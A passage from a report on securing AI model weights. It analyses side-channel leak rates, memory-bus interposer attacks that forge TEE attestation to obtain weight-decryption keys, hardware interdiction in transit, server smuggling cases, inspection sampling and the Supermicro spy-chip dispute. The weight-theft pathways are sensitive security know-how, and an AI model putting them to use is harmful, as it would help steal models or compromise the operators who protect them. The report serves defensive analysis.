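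In all four experiments, the sensor was close to the chip or on its power cable. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence of a threat from an intruder, a technician or a planted sensor than of one from a van outside.

Recovering a model's architecture is the result most likely to carry over to data-center accelerators. Their power draw also varies from layer to layer, and the graphics card in the power-cable experiment is more similar to a data-center GPU than a microcontroller is. However, the architecture alone does not let a thief run the model. RAND also considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is much smaller and more employees need to know it.

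Weight recovery from a microcontroller or a Jetson Nano is weaker evidence that the attack would work in a data center. A large GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, often for several users' requests, and it sits beside other GPUs doing similar work. A sensor picks up all of this activity mixed together. The attacker would also have to recover about 40,000 times as many weights from a trillion-weight model as from ResNet-50.

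### Why keys are easier to leak than models

Even if an attacker could separate the signals perfectly, the size of the model would remain a problem. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, a leak of that size would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. The rates below are illustrative, not measurements:

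| Leak rate | 256-bit key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | About a quarter of a second | About 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Less than a millisecond | About 93 days |

This supports RAND's view that side channels threaten keys more than whole models, but how much more depends on the model and the attacker. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights would take about two years to extract at 1,000 bits per second. An attacker with 100 sensors, each recovering a different part of the terabyte at that rate, would need about two and a half years. Placing 100 sensors inside a data center without being discovered would be very hard, and anyone capable of it would probably have easier ways to get the weights.

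A stolen model can still work if many of its weights are slightly wrong, and operators often round weights to four bits to save memory. Rounding a trillion weights to four bits would only halve the 250 years. A key has to be exactly right, but the attacker can test guesses. If a side channel reveals all but 40 bits of a key, about 1.1 trillion combinations remain, which modern computers can feasibly search.

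A thief with the key still needs the encrypted files or a connection to a system that accepts the key. The key may also be hard to extract, because manufacturers design some security chips to resist side-channel attacks.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are, and their estimates for all kinds of attack varied most for the most capable attackers. Secrecy may explain some of that disagreement, but even an undisclosed technique would have to leak about 3 million bits per second to copy a terabyte in a month.

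## Probing running servers and the limits of confidential computing

A running server that decrypts model weights has to hold the key. Confidential computing protects the key, and the weights it unlocks, by encrypting main memory, isolating the program that uses the data, and letting a remote party check the machine before sending it the key. In 2025, researchers defeated these protections on Intel and AMD server processors by attaching inexpensive devices to the memory.

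### What confidential computing promises

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the cloud company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, such as Intel, and the customer who controls the data. If this separation works, AI developers can keep their model weights on rented servers without having to trust the cloud company's administrators.

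Intel's older system, SGX, protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can start and stop a protected one but cannot read its memory.

Nvidia extends this protection to its accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines TDX with Nvidia's confidential mode. The system encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, and is meant to protect the weights everywhere from main memory to GPU memory. The paper measures speed, so it provides no evidence of how well the system resists physical probing.

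### How a key reaches the accelerator

Designs differ, but a developer could release a weight-decryption key to a TDX server with Nvidia GPUs like this:

| Step | What happens | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer puts encrypted weights on the server and keeps the key in a separate key service | The key service and its staff |
| 2 | The server starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor records hashes (digital fingerprints) of its software | The processor and its firmware |
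| 3 | The GPU starts in confidential mode and produces a signed report | Nvidia's hardware, firmware and signing keys |
| 4 | The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and requests a report containing its public key and a random number from the key service | The code in the virtual machine |
| 5 | Intel's signing software on the server signs that report | The secrecy of the processor's signing keys |
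| 6 | The key service compares both reports with approved values | The approved values, and the assumption that both reports describe the same machine |
| 7 | The key service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it | Main-memory encryption, because the virtual machine now holds the weight key |
| 8 | The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link | The keys for that link and the protection of GPU memory |

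The signature in step 5 depends on a chain of keys, which *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave creates a key and uses it to sign reports. A second Intel enclave signs that key with its own key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which it derives from secrets inside the processor. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, and the key service checks the chain back to Intel. Anyone who copies the PCK can therefore sign false reports that pass this check.

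Rezabek and colleagues also point out that these reports identify the code a machine is running but not its location. A valid report could come from a guarded data center or from a workshop where someone has opened the server and attached probes.

### What an attacker can learn from the memory bus

Main memory comes on removable modules that fit into slots on the server board. Data travels between the modules and the processor over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot. An attacker can use a passive interposer to record the traffic, or an active one to alter it as well.

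Encryption hides the data on the bus but not necessarily the addresses. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) cites Membuster, an earlier attack in which researchers watched which addresses an SGX-protected dictionary program used and worked out which English words someone had looked up. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000.

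The encrypted data can also leak information, because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically:

**ciphertext = E(key, address, data)**

Here E is the encryption function, and the ciphertext is its output. Including the address makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores only "yes" or "no" at one memory address, and an observer sees ciphertexts A, B and A there in turn. The observer can tell that the first and third answers match without being able to decrypt either. If the observer also knows the first answer was "yes," the second must be "no" and the third "yes."

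Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract signing keys. To produce a signature, the software processes a secret number a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a small table. If it handles four bits at a time, the table has only 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries, then matched the lookups they saw on the bus against it.

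The secret number is used for only one signature, but it is enough to reveal the long-term key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. They are related to the message hash h, the one-time secret k and the private key d by:

**s = (h + r × d) / k**

The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. An observer who learns k can solve the equation for d, the only remaining unknown. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain an Intel attestation key.

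Building such a dictionary for model weights would be much harder. The underlying cipher, AES, encrypts 16-byte blocks, so a block of one-byte weights has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. However, a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by analyzing ciphertexts, so direct extraction may be possible for some models.

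Deterministic encryption also lacks a freshness check, so the processor cannot detect old data that someone has put back into memory. An attacker who can alter memory traffic might save the ciphertext of a permission setting while it is "allowed" and restore it after the program changes the setting to "denied." The processor would decrypt the old value normally.

The version of SGX for personal computers avoided this problem by changing an input to the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel's server design gave up those guarantees to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. This trade-off is awkward for large AI models, since a one-terabyte model would need about 2,000 times as much encrypted memory as the older design offered.

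### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Three attacks disclosed in 2025 used interposers to exploit these weaknesses:

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
| Protection broken | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Interposer | Active | Passive | Passive |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
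| What the researchers obtained | Access to protected memory | An Intel attestation key | An Intel attestation key and private keys from protected programs |
| Effect on Nvidia's protection | None reported | None reported | Indirect, through the host processor's attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. The attacker can then use an address they control to reach data that the processor treats as protected. The researchers' earlier attack on AMD processors, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but KU Leuven says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

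The fixes failed partly because the interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on, so a startup check for two addresses that lead to the same place misses it. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that, once on, the interposer silently redirects protected addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. Intel acknowledges that on SGX the method gives arbitrary read and write access to protected memory and can be used against attestation keys.

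WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the interposer from readily available second-hand electronics. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says they obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They then used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts private, and received the secret on which its encryption depends.

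In TEE.fail, the same group extended the approach to newer servers, including ones with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. The Intel machine had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, so installing every available update would not have prevented the attack.

TEE.fail requires control over the server's software as well as physical access. Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, to activate TDX or SGX, and the researchers could watch only one channel. They modified the operating system's kernel (its core) to route the data they wanted through that channel, and they also controlled the timing of the protected program. A cloud operator already has this control over its own machines, but an intruder or repair technician would have to gain it, for example through an altered BMC.

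Once an attacker has an attestation key, stealing a model can become largely a remote operation. The attacker sends the key service a false report that lists the approved software and includes the attacker's own public key. If the service accepts the report, it encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it back, and the attacker can decrypt it outside any TEE. A dishonest operator already has the encrypted weights on its drives and can use the weight key to decrypt them.

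The compromised processor doesn't have to belong to the target. Chuang and colleagues say they could use their leaked key to sign forged attestation data for any processor. If a key service accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel server, an attacker can buy one and extract its key in private, without going near the developer's data center.

### How Nvidia's protection failed

TEE.fail forged the host processor's attestation report and presented it with an Nvidia report from a different computer. The attack did not read GPU memory or extract a key from an Nvidia chip. TEE.fail tested it on two applications that used dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

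This works because step 6 of the key release assumes that both reports describe the same machine. Nvidia's report can be genuine even if the GPU it describes is not in the computer requesting the key. Better checks could link the two reports, but the host would still be a weak point because the weight key passes through its main memory before the weights reach the GPU.

The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that many research prototypes without hardware support from the manufacturer leave data unencrypted in GPU memory. It also reports that an attacker with specialized hardware could inject malicious traffic into the link between processor and GPU. Nvidia's encrypted link makes such injection harder. Data-center GPUs also usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. These obstacles make a physical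 attack on the GPU more difficult, but they don't show that its memory would withstand an attack by a well-equipped laboratory.

### Physical attacks outside the vendors' threat models

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work, but say their products were never meant to stop them. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it excluded such attacks, and it does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors. AMD plans no mitigation either, because SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

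Some users believe confidential computing protects against more than its vendors claim. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says that the hardware detects replayed or remapped memory, but Intel says its SGX server encryption provides no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities. A developer relying on the general description may think it has a defense that the manufacturer does not claim to provide.

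How much the exclusion matters depends on who holds the server. A developer with its own data center can guard the machines and control who opens them. Employees, repair technicians and intruders are still risks, but the developer can act on them itself.

A developer that rents servers has to rely on the cloud company's guards and employees. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That argument is persuasive for ordinary customer data but less so for a leading AI model, which might be valuable enough to justify the risk. It also doesn't cover a technician acting alone or a government that orders the provider to cooperate. Confidential computing protects the renter from software attacks by the provider, but the renter must still trust the provider's physical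 security.

The exclusion is hardest to accept when customers don't know who holds the hardware or have reason to distrust them. Some blockchain networks admit any computer that presents a valid attestation, and their users rely on TEEs so that they don't have to trust the computer's owner. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, an Ethereum system that handles millions of dollars each month, could extract secrets and profit from advance knowledge of transactions without being detected. WireTap recommends that such networks stop admitting arbitrary participants.

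An AI developer would face the same problem if it sent encrypted weights to customers to run on their own servers. A customer could take as long as it liked, and would have full control of the operating system and no guards to avoid. The vendors' position is consistent, but it leaves out the customer, who is the most obvious attacker in this case.

### Fixes and further attacks in 2026

Software cannot fix the encryption in existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the memory encryption engine through microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can change after sale. The researchers expect interposer attacks to remain viable for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly calls it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

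Intel offers an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. It would do little against TEE.fail, which is passive and makes no changes that an integrity check could detect.

Other proposals leave the processor vulnerable but try to establish who has custody of it. A key service can keep a list of processors in secure locations and send keys only to those. An attacker who buys a server and extracts its attestation key then can't use it to get keys from the service, as long as the service verifies which processor's key signed each attestation report. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse TEEs, which gives customers someone to hold responsible for physical security.

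Rezabek and colleagues designed a more elaborate check that combines the TDX report with one from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records what a computer ran at startup. The cloud company certifies the chip, so a customer can confirm that both reports came from the same physical machine in that company's data center. The researchers built the system on Google Cloud servers and proved mathematically that it prevents relayed reports, assuming, among other things, that the cloud company protects the machine from physical tampering. The check therefore would not stop someone who fits an interposer inside the approved building.

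*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that requires no interposer. The researchers exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on AMD's built-in security processor. They then used weak access controls on the chip's fuses, which store permanent secrets, to extract the seed for its attestation keys. The result applies to one older processor family, but it shows that guarding the server room does not by itself keep attestation keys secret.

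### RAND's recommendation after these attacks

RAND reported in 2024 that its experts overwhelmingly agreed confidential computing was a "strategic next step" for protecting weights, and that they considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. The judgment about readiness is now out of date. Google announced a cloud service with confidential Nvidia H100 GPUs in May 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, and by August 2026 researchers were measuring the performance of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs.

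RAND also set conditions that the 2025 attacks make harder to meet. Its benchmark for stopping standard operations by leading states says the TEE should protect against physical attacks, which RAND noted GPU TEEs did not yet do. It also says the weight key should be generated inside the TEE and stay there, and that the TEE should run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. TEE.fail undermines the requirement that the key stay inside the TEE on the host processor, even without forged attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a protected program on Secret Network, and signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP.

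The recommendation still holds for many other attacks. A remote hacker who takes over the hypervisor can't read the weights directly from memory. Memory encryption also protects against cold-boot attacks, in which a thief cuts the power and reads what remains on the memory modules. In the running example, an altered BMC that controls the host's operating system would no longer be enough by itself to steal the weights, provided the developer releases the weight key only to a protected virtual machine.

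The attacker in that example might also add an interposer while the freight company holds the server. Battering RAM's interposer is cheap and stays inactive until someone switches it on, so it could pass a startup check after delivery. The researchers demonstrated it on machines they already had, and a hidden version would need a way to receive the signal that switches it on and to remain unnoticed in the memory slot. A buyer who checks only the server's attestation report would be unlikely to find it.

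## Intercepting hardware in transit

An attacker who intercepts a server in transit has private time to fit an interposer or alter the BMC. Unlike a thief, the attacker must then deliver the server on time and in a condition the buyer will accept.

The fullest public description comes from *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article on signals intelligence (SIGINT) from the NSA's internal newsletter. According to the article, staff intercept servers and routers on their way to targets, take them to a secret location and install "beacon implants," which later contact the NSA's computers. They then repackage the equipment and put it back into transit. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014, using documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden.

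### From the order to the delivery

The attacker first has to learn what the target has ordered, from whom, and when it will ship. A partly redacted 2013 slide, published by The Intercept as *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13* (2019), outlines how the NSA did this for a classified internet-phone network. Analysts discovered detailed plans for the network, identified an equipment order and tracked it into China. They also worked with the agency's hacking unit to get into the computers of key support staff. A buyer could notice this step only as an ordinary computer intrusion, perhaps long before anything shipped. Resellers and freight companies also know about orders, so an attacker may not need to hack the buyer.

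Diverting the shipment requires help from the carrier or customs, or someone who can take it without their help. Governments have an advantage because they can stop freight legally. In 1985, US customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a Hughes Aircraft crate at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it, according to a court decision described in Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. For the 2013 operation, NSA staff drafted urgent cables to overseas stations and foreign partners to coordinate people on the ground. The sender or buyer might notice a missing scan or an unexplained stop, but a cooperating carrier can record the stop as a routine delay.

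An attacker who supplies the hardware does not need to divert it. *Everybody Does It*, The Intercept's review of the Snowden documents on supply chains, cites a US intelligence page on France's foreign intelligence service, which reportedly delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and by 2004 could read everything the machines processed. The claim came from a source with only indirect access.

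Opening and altering the equipment requires a private workshop, the right tools and an implant that the attacker has already tested on the same hardware model. The implant may be a component or altered firmware. An AI server with eight GPUs can weigh more than 100 kilograms, so the workshop needs lifting equipment. The work may leave scratches or a disturbed cable. Many servers have a switch that records when someone opens the case, although an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to erase that record.

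Resealing depends on knowing what the package looked like. In the 2013 operation, the NSA gave a partner agency documents taken from hacked computers. The slide describes these documents as critical to duplicating the original packing. Anyone who compares the box with the sender's photographs or seal numbers may notice a poor copy.

The attacker has to return the shipment before its absence causes concern. Suppose a carrier promises delivery in three days but normally takes two. If the attacker spends four hours taking a server to a workshop, ten altering it and four returning it, the server arrives 18 hours later than usual but still on time. Altering ten servers one after another would take 100 hours in the workshop, making the shipment days late. Attackers therefore have reason to alter only a few machines, unless they have several teams or a very quick method.

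### What the NSA documents establish

The 2010 article includes two photographs. According to their captions, one shows staff carefully opening intercepted packages, and the other shows a "load station" implanting a beacon. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* points out that the name and logo of Cisco, a maker of network equipment, are visible on a box. The photographs support the claim that the NSA opened a package from Cisco, but they don't identify the product or show how the implant worked.

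The article also describes a success in Syria, where the NSA knew the state telecommunications company would use the intercepted devices in its internet backbone. Several months later, one of the beacons contacted the agency, whose staff found that the mobile-phone network used the same backbone. The NSA could then collect records of who called whom and where they were.

An attacker who alters a server in transit can't choose where the buyer will install it, and may wait months for the implant to make contact. The server could end up in a cluster that runs the developer's best model, or in one that never holds valuable weights. An operator that missed the implant on delivery has another chance to detect it when it first contacts the attacker.

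In the article, written for a newsletter for colleagues, the NSA's hacking unit describes its own interdictions as "some of the most productive operations" it runs, but gives no count of attempts or failures. The 2013 slide describes the agency as well placed for "future opportunities" but lists no intelligence from the altered equipment. Together, the documents are strong evidence that a leading state can carry out every step. They don't show how often it succeeds, and none of the targets described was an AI developer.

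Cisco objected publicly within days. Its general counsel wrote in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy* that the company did not help any government weaken its products, and that governments should not interfere with lawful deliveries. Chief executive John Chambers then wrote to President Obama, "We simply cannot operate this way," and asked for standards of conduct for government surveillance, according to *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014).

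Cisco's technical response was more limited because the company had few details to act on. In *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco concluded that the 2010 article named no specific Cisco products, explained no implant techniques and revealed no new vulnerabilities. It advised customers to harden their networks and watch for unexpected traffic. This advice addresses what an implant does after installation, when the customer has another chance to detect it.

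### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities wanted to catch chips being illegally diverted to China and used trackers only in shipments under investigation. Five other people, all in the server business, said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

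People usually found the trackers in the packaging. In one 2024 case, two sources described large trackers on the boxes of a Dell shipment and smaller ones hidden inside the packaging and the servers. Dell said it was not aware of a government program to place trackers in its shipments. US agents sometimes need only administrative approval to place trackers, and they can do so with or without the company's knowledge.

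If the sources are right, someone working with US authorities opened AI servers, or got access to them before they were packed, and added hidden trackers. The sources did not know who installed the trackers or when, so some of the servers may not have been intercepted in transit. A tracker is also much simpler than an implant meant to steal weights. It needs power and a way to report its position, but doesn't have to work with the server's electronics or firmware.

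Some recipients found the trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen images of resellers removing them. In a US criminal case, an affidavit quotes one conspirator telling another to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia chips. These people knew roughly what they were looking for, and some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. Their success is weak evidence about the chance of finding a small implant of unknown design, and the number of trackers they missed is unknown.

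### What smuggling cases show about custody records

A custody record lists everyone who held a piece of equipment, with times, places and any seal numbers. It should expose an unexplained gap in a server's journey. Recent US smuggling prosecutions suggest that such records can be false for long periods without the manufacturer noticing.

The Justice Department made the largest case public in March 2026, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors alleged that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their final user. A logistics company allegedly repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy auditors. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded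 two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas and their boxes.

The checks were also weak. KEYT, a California television station, reported an allegation that one auditor received photographs and videos of the staged servers while enjoying entertainment that the company under review had paid for.

One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty and a third defendant remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The company is not a defendant.

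Other cases involve simpler deception. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested a California business owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, the Justice Department announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment cites a packing list for 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). An alleged conspirator soon told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

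In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme involving $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs. Prosecutors said shipments went out under descriptions such as "adapter modules" (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). In a related complaint, prosecutors alleged that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*).

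These cases involve diversion for resale, and no account alleges that anyone altered the equipment to spy on its user. Diversion is easier to hide than interdiction in one important respect, because the supposed buyer helps deceive the manufacturer. In an interdiction, the real buyer is waiting for the server and has good reason to examine it. The smugglers also didn't have to return the equipment to its delivery route, as an interdiction requires.

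The cases still show the limits of the records. A packing list records only what the sender declared, and a sticker identifies only the object it is stuck to. If a manufacturer can lose track of hundreds of servers, it may not notice one that spends an extra night in a warehouse. The final user of a smuggled server is even more exposed because they can't ask the manufacturer to confirm who has handled it.

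### Seals, serial numbers and undisclosed routes

A tamper-evident seal is tape, a label or a lock meant to tear, break or leave a mark when someone opens the package. It doesn't keep anyone out, so it is useful only if the recipient knows what an intact seal looks like and checks it. An attacker might try to avoid detection by lifting the seal and putting it back, replacing it with a copy, or opening the package where the seal doesn't cover it.

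According to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, Greenwald wrote that the NSA repackaged devices "with a factory seal." The 2010 article itself mentions repackaging but no seals. In the smuggling case, people reportedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. That is weak evidence that purpose-made seals can be moved the same way, but better evidence that a sticker doesn't prove a server's identity.

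Individually numbered seals make substitution harder because the attacker has to reproduce the right number. The sender should give the buyer the numbers and photographs separately from the shipment. If the attacker has hacked an email account containing the numbers and photographs, these may help the attacker make a better copy, as the packing documents did in the NSA's 2013 operation.

Serial-number checks work better when the buyer reads the numbers electronically from the components and compares them with the manufacturer's list. This can reveal a substituted drive or network card, unless the replacement reports the old part's number. It would not help in the running example, because an attacker who changes only the BMC's firmware leaves every original part in place, with its original number.

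Cisco tried to make targeting harder by hiding where equipment was going. In The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company shipped equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected with them. Some customers collected equipment from a distributor. If an attacker knows that one of 20 identical shipments is for the target but not which one, altering a single shipment gives a 5% chance of reaching the target. Altering all 20 takes far more work and creates 20 chances of discovery.

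Stewart did not claim that this guaranteed protection. He said that Cisco had no control over a package once a carrier had it, according to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses*, though he considered the risk low for most customers. A false address fails if the attacker can read the real order. It is also less convincing for AI hardware, because few buyers order a thousand high-end servers and few buildings have enough power to run them.

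### Inspection on arrival

A buyer can inspect the packaging, open the case and compare the parts with those in a trusted machine, or read the firmware and compare it with the manufacturer's version. NIST's controls cover both custody and inspection, but the result of an inspection depends on what the inspector can recognize. Stewart told The Register that Cisco had searched its routers for spy chips and found none, but acknowledged that the company did not know what the NSA's devices might look like.

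A secret US intelligence report from 2009, quoted by The Intercept, acknowledged that American agencies lacked the access or technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably. The hardware security researcher Joe FitzPatrick told the same publication that only destructive testing against a known good example could confirm that a server hadn't been tampered with, and that defining such an example was difficult to impossible. Because this testing destroys the server, operators can use it only on a sample.

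Sampling works poorly against an attacker who alters very few machines. If a buyer receives 1,000 servers, one of them altered, and inspects 50 at random, the chance that the sample includes the altered one is 50/1,000, or 5%. If ten are altered, the chance of missing all of them is a product of ten fractions:

**P(miss all ten) = (950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60**

The sample therefore has about a 40% chance of including at least one. Larger samples give these results:

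| Servers inspected out of 1,000 | Chance of including the only altered server | Chance of including at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% |
| 250 | 25% | 94% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% |

An inspector may examine an altered server and still miss the alteration. Suppose each inspection of an altered server has a 30% chance of finding the alteration. With 50 servers inspected, the chance of detecting a single altered server falls from 5% to 1.5%. With ten altered servers, the chance of detecting at least one falls from 40% to about 14%, if each inspection succeeds or fails independently.

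An attacker may need to alter only one server, if that server receives a credential that gives access to the rest of the cluster. A buyer can run automated checks, such as firmware comparisons, on every machine and physically examine a sample. The buyer should choose the sample at random after delivery, so that nobody handling the freight knows which servers will be examined. The buyer should also examine any server that arrived late or with a gap in its custody record.

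## Components and chips altered before delivery

Comparing a delivered server with a trusted one works only if the trusted one is unaltered. If someone altered the hardware at the factory, both machines may contain the same extra part, and the inspector will then find no difference. Tampering at the factory may also leave no delivery delay or broken seal to notice.

Before delivery, an attacker can add a part to a finished circuit board, replace a genuine part with an altered one, or change a chip's circuits during design or manufacture.

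| Alteration | What the attacker needs | What access results | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part added to a finished board | Time with the board, soldering tools and knowledge of its wiring | Control or observation of the wires the part touches | A server maker or buyer who compares the board with a genuine one |
| Substituted part | An altered part that fits and works like the original, and a way into the maker's stock | Whatever the original part could reach | The server maker, by testing incoming parts |
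| Change inside a chip | Access to the layout files or the production process | Potentially everything the chip handles | The chip designer, with an electron microscope and the original layout |

A substituted part can be hard to notice because the number and placement of parts stay the same. MITRE's *Hardware Supply Chain*, an entry written for space systems, lists near-specification counterfeits as an example and warns that altered equipment can behave normally through acceptance testing. Criminals already sell counterfeit chips for profit. According to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), US authorities charged the broker VisionTech in 2010 with selling fake chips, many of them destined for systems such as train brakes and fighter-jet radar. The case is evidence that substituted chips can enter sensitive supply chains, but not that spies have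 used this route.

### The dispute over Supermicro's boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, a California company. Krebs on Security (2018) described the alleged chip as the size of a grain of rice. *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (iMore, 2018) relays Bloomberg's claim that members of China's army forced factories to add the chips.

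Fortune (2018) reported that unnamed US officials told Bloomberg the chips let spies modify a server's operating system and control the machine remotely. Security experts working for Amazon supposedly found the chips in 2015 on servers from Elemental, a company Amazon was about to buy. Apple supposedly found them the same year.

The companies denied Bloomberg's report in unusually direct terms. Apple (2018) said there was "no truth to these claims" and that repeated internal investigations had found no evidence for them. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* denied that Amazon had ever found malicious chips in Supermicro boards or joined a government investigation. Supermicro's chief executive said the company had found no malicious components and that Bloomberg had not produced an affected board, according to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook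 in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018). That December, an outside audit of old and new Supermicro boards also found no evidence of such chips, iMore reported.

Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the claim plausible but did not believe it. He noted that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also denied it, and argued that if spies had put chips on boards in large numbers, someone would already have published a photograph of one.

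Bloomberg stood by its story and later expanded it. *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021) described three cases, only one of which involved an added chip. In that case, it reported, the FBI had warned several companies in 2015 about an extra chip containing backdoor code. The other two cases involved code hidden in the startup chips of Defense Department servers and malware from a supplier's update site.

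One of Bloomberg's sources said the chip had been "architected onto the final device," DatacenterDynamics reported. If so, the chip was part of the board's design, and an inspector would need the original drawings to detect it, because comparing one board with another would reveal nothing. Bloomberg theorized that China had infiltrated Supermicro or one of its manufacturers, but did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing.

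Supermicro (2021) rejected the new article and said the NSA had told Bloomberg it could not confirm the claims. Hackett (2021) called the original investigation "widely disputed" in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*.

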